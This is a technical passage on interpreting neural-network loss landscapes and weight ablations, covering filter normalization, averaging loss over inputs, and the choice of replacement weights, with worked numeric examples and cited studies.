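To compare networks whose weights have different sizes, Li and colleagues match the random direction to the network. A filter is the group of weights that produces one channel of a convolutional layer's output, or one neuron in a fully connected layer. Filter normalization draws a random vector d and rescales the part belonging to each filter:

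d_ij ← (d_ij / ‖d_ij‖) ‖θ_ij‖

where θ_ij contains the trained weights of filter j in layer i. At α = 0.1, every filter then moves by a tenth of its own length. In the two-weight network each weight is its own filter, so the move multiplies each weight by 0.9 or 1.1. The possible losses are the same from (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

When Li and colleagues replotted the VGG-9 networks along filter-normalized directions, most of the difference in width disappeared. The large-batch networks were slightly sharper and had higher test error, with or without weight decay. Normalizing each layer as a whole worked less well, and in one comparison the flatter network had the higher test error.

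Filter normalization removes the effect of rescaling a whole layer but not always the effect of rescaling one neuron. Suppose an output neuron receives signals of size 1 from two hidden neurons through weights of 1. Moving these weights by a tenth of their combined length changes each weight, and therefore its contribution to the output, by about 0.1. Suppose the first hidden neuron's incoming weights are then multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weight is divided by 10. The output neuron's two weights are now 0.1 and 1, and moving them by a tenth of their combined length changes each by about 0.07. But the first neuron's signal is now 10, so the change to its weight alters the output by about 0.7. The network appears much more sensitive, although it computes the same function.

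*Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) found that values still exploded along filter-normalized directions for some networks, and concluded that the field still lacks an optimal normalization. The choice of normalization may matter little for some questions, since *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reached mostly the same conclusions with and without filter normalization in experiments on small networks.

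An ablation line needs no normalization, because the ablation fixes the displacement, and changing its length would make it a different ablation. Normalization is useful for the random control because it makes the two displacements equal in length. Removing a whole filter moves its weights by ‖θ_ij‖, and filter normalization gives a random vector in the same filter that length.

### Averages over inputs

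Opposite effects on different inputs can cancel in the average loss at every point of a line. Suppose a network's output on two inputs is a single weight w, the correct outputs are 1 and 0, and the loss is the absolute error. The trained weight is 1, so moving it a fraction α of the way to zero gives an output of 1 − α on both inputs.

| α | Loss, correct output 1 | Loss, correct output 0 | Average |
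|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average loss is flat along the whole line, even though the weight completely determines the output. Averaging the size of the change in loss on each input would reveal this dependence, since that average rises from 0 to 1, but measuring the average loss at more values of α or taking its derivatives wouldn't reveal it.

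Averaging can also hide a rare effect. If an ablation raises the loss by 2 nats on one text in 1,000 and leaves the others unchanged, the average rises by only 0.002 nats. Ablating a component that stores a single fact could have this effect.

The average loss curve can also have a different shape from all the curves for individual inputs. Suppose the loss on each of 100 inputs is zero until some value of α and then jumps to 1, with the 100 jumps evenly spaced along the line. The average then rises in an almost straight line, which could be misread as gradual damage on each input.

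Moving a language model's weights in one direction can affect some tasks much more than others. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests for ten steps, its safety score collapsed quickly along the resulting direction while its scores on the other benchmarks held up. They also compared two gradients, one from training on code with hidden security flaws and one from training on secure code. General knowledge scores held up for about the same distance along both, but safety failed much sooner along the insecure direction.

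The average curve is enough to show how much an ablation harms overall performance on a dataset. Per-input curves are necessary for claims that the network doesn't use a component, that the component matters only for certain inputs, or that the damage begins at a particular strength. They take no extra runs, since the software computes each input's loss before averaging. If there are too many curves to inspect, the experimenter can plot the spread in loss across inputs at each α and examine the inputs whose loss changes most.

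### Zero, initial weights or a random draw

Lines that start from the same intact network can end at different replacements for the ablated weights. Take a network with output w, a correct output of 1, a trained weight of 1 and loss ½(1 − w)². If the replacement is r, the loss along the line is

L(α) = ½α²(1 − r)²

Suppose the initial weight was 0.4, drawn from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.4.

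| Replacement | Loss along the line | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.5α² | 0.5 |
| Initial weight, 0.4 | 0.18α² | 0.18 |
| A new draw of −0.4 | 0.98α² | 0.98 |
| Average over many draws | 0.58α² | 0.58 |

The line to zero shows how the loss changes as the part's contribution disappears, which suits components that add up to the full weights. In a layer without a skip connection, setting the weights to zero also blocks the signal from earlier layers, so the curve includes the effect of removing everything those layers computed.

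The loss along the line from the trained weights of one part of the network to its initial weights shows how much the trained network depends on what training changed in that part. A layer can be essential and still have a flat curve if its initial weights already worked as well as the trained ones. Computing the curve requires a saved copy of the initial weights, and the result is sensitive to any rescaling of the weights since initialization.

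With a new random draw of the part's weights, the curve also includes the effect of that part no longer matching the rest of the network. This mismatch probably explains why new random weights did so much damage in Zhang and colleagues' small MNIST network. One draw can be unusually harmful or harmless, so the experimenter should average the curves for several draws and report their spread.

When loss rises in the middle of a line from trained weights to a random draw, weakened signals may be the cause, as they can be between two trained networks. If the trained and random weights have equal length and are at right angles, their midpoint (α = 0.5) is 71% as long as either.

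In the example, random weights raise the loss by 0.58 on average, while setting the weight to zero raises it by 0.5. The extra 0.08 comes from the random weight's own output. Li and Janson (2024) make a similar distinction for activations in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They call the removal of useful information "deletion" and the harm from misleading information in the replacement value "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they replace a part's activation with the constant that gives the lowest loss.

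They tested this on the attention heads and other blocks of GPT-2 small, using sentences the model had to complete with the right name. For the median component, replacing the activation with the best constant caused only 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33% as much as replacing it with its mean. They define all the additional damage as spoofing. These results concern activations, so the proportions may differ for weights.

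The same method doesn't transfer directly to weights. A constant activation carries no information about the input, but a weight still processes the input whatever its value, so choosing the ablated weights to minimize the loss would simply retrain them. For a single neuron, though, an experimenter can set the incoming weights to zero and choose the bias that minimizes the loss. The neuron then gives the same output for every input, and the line from the intact neuron to this one shows the effect of gradually removing its information, with as little spoofing as possible at α = 1.
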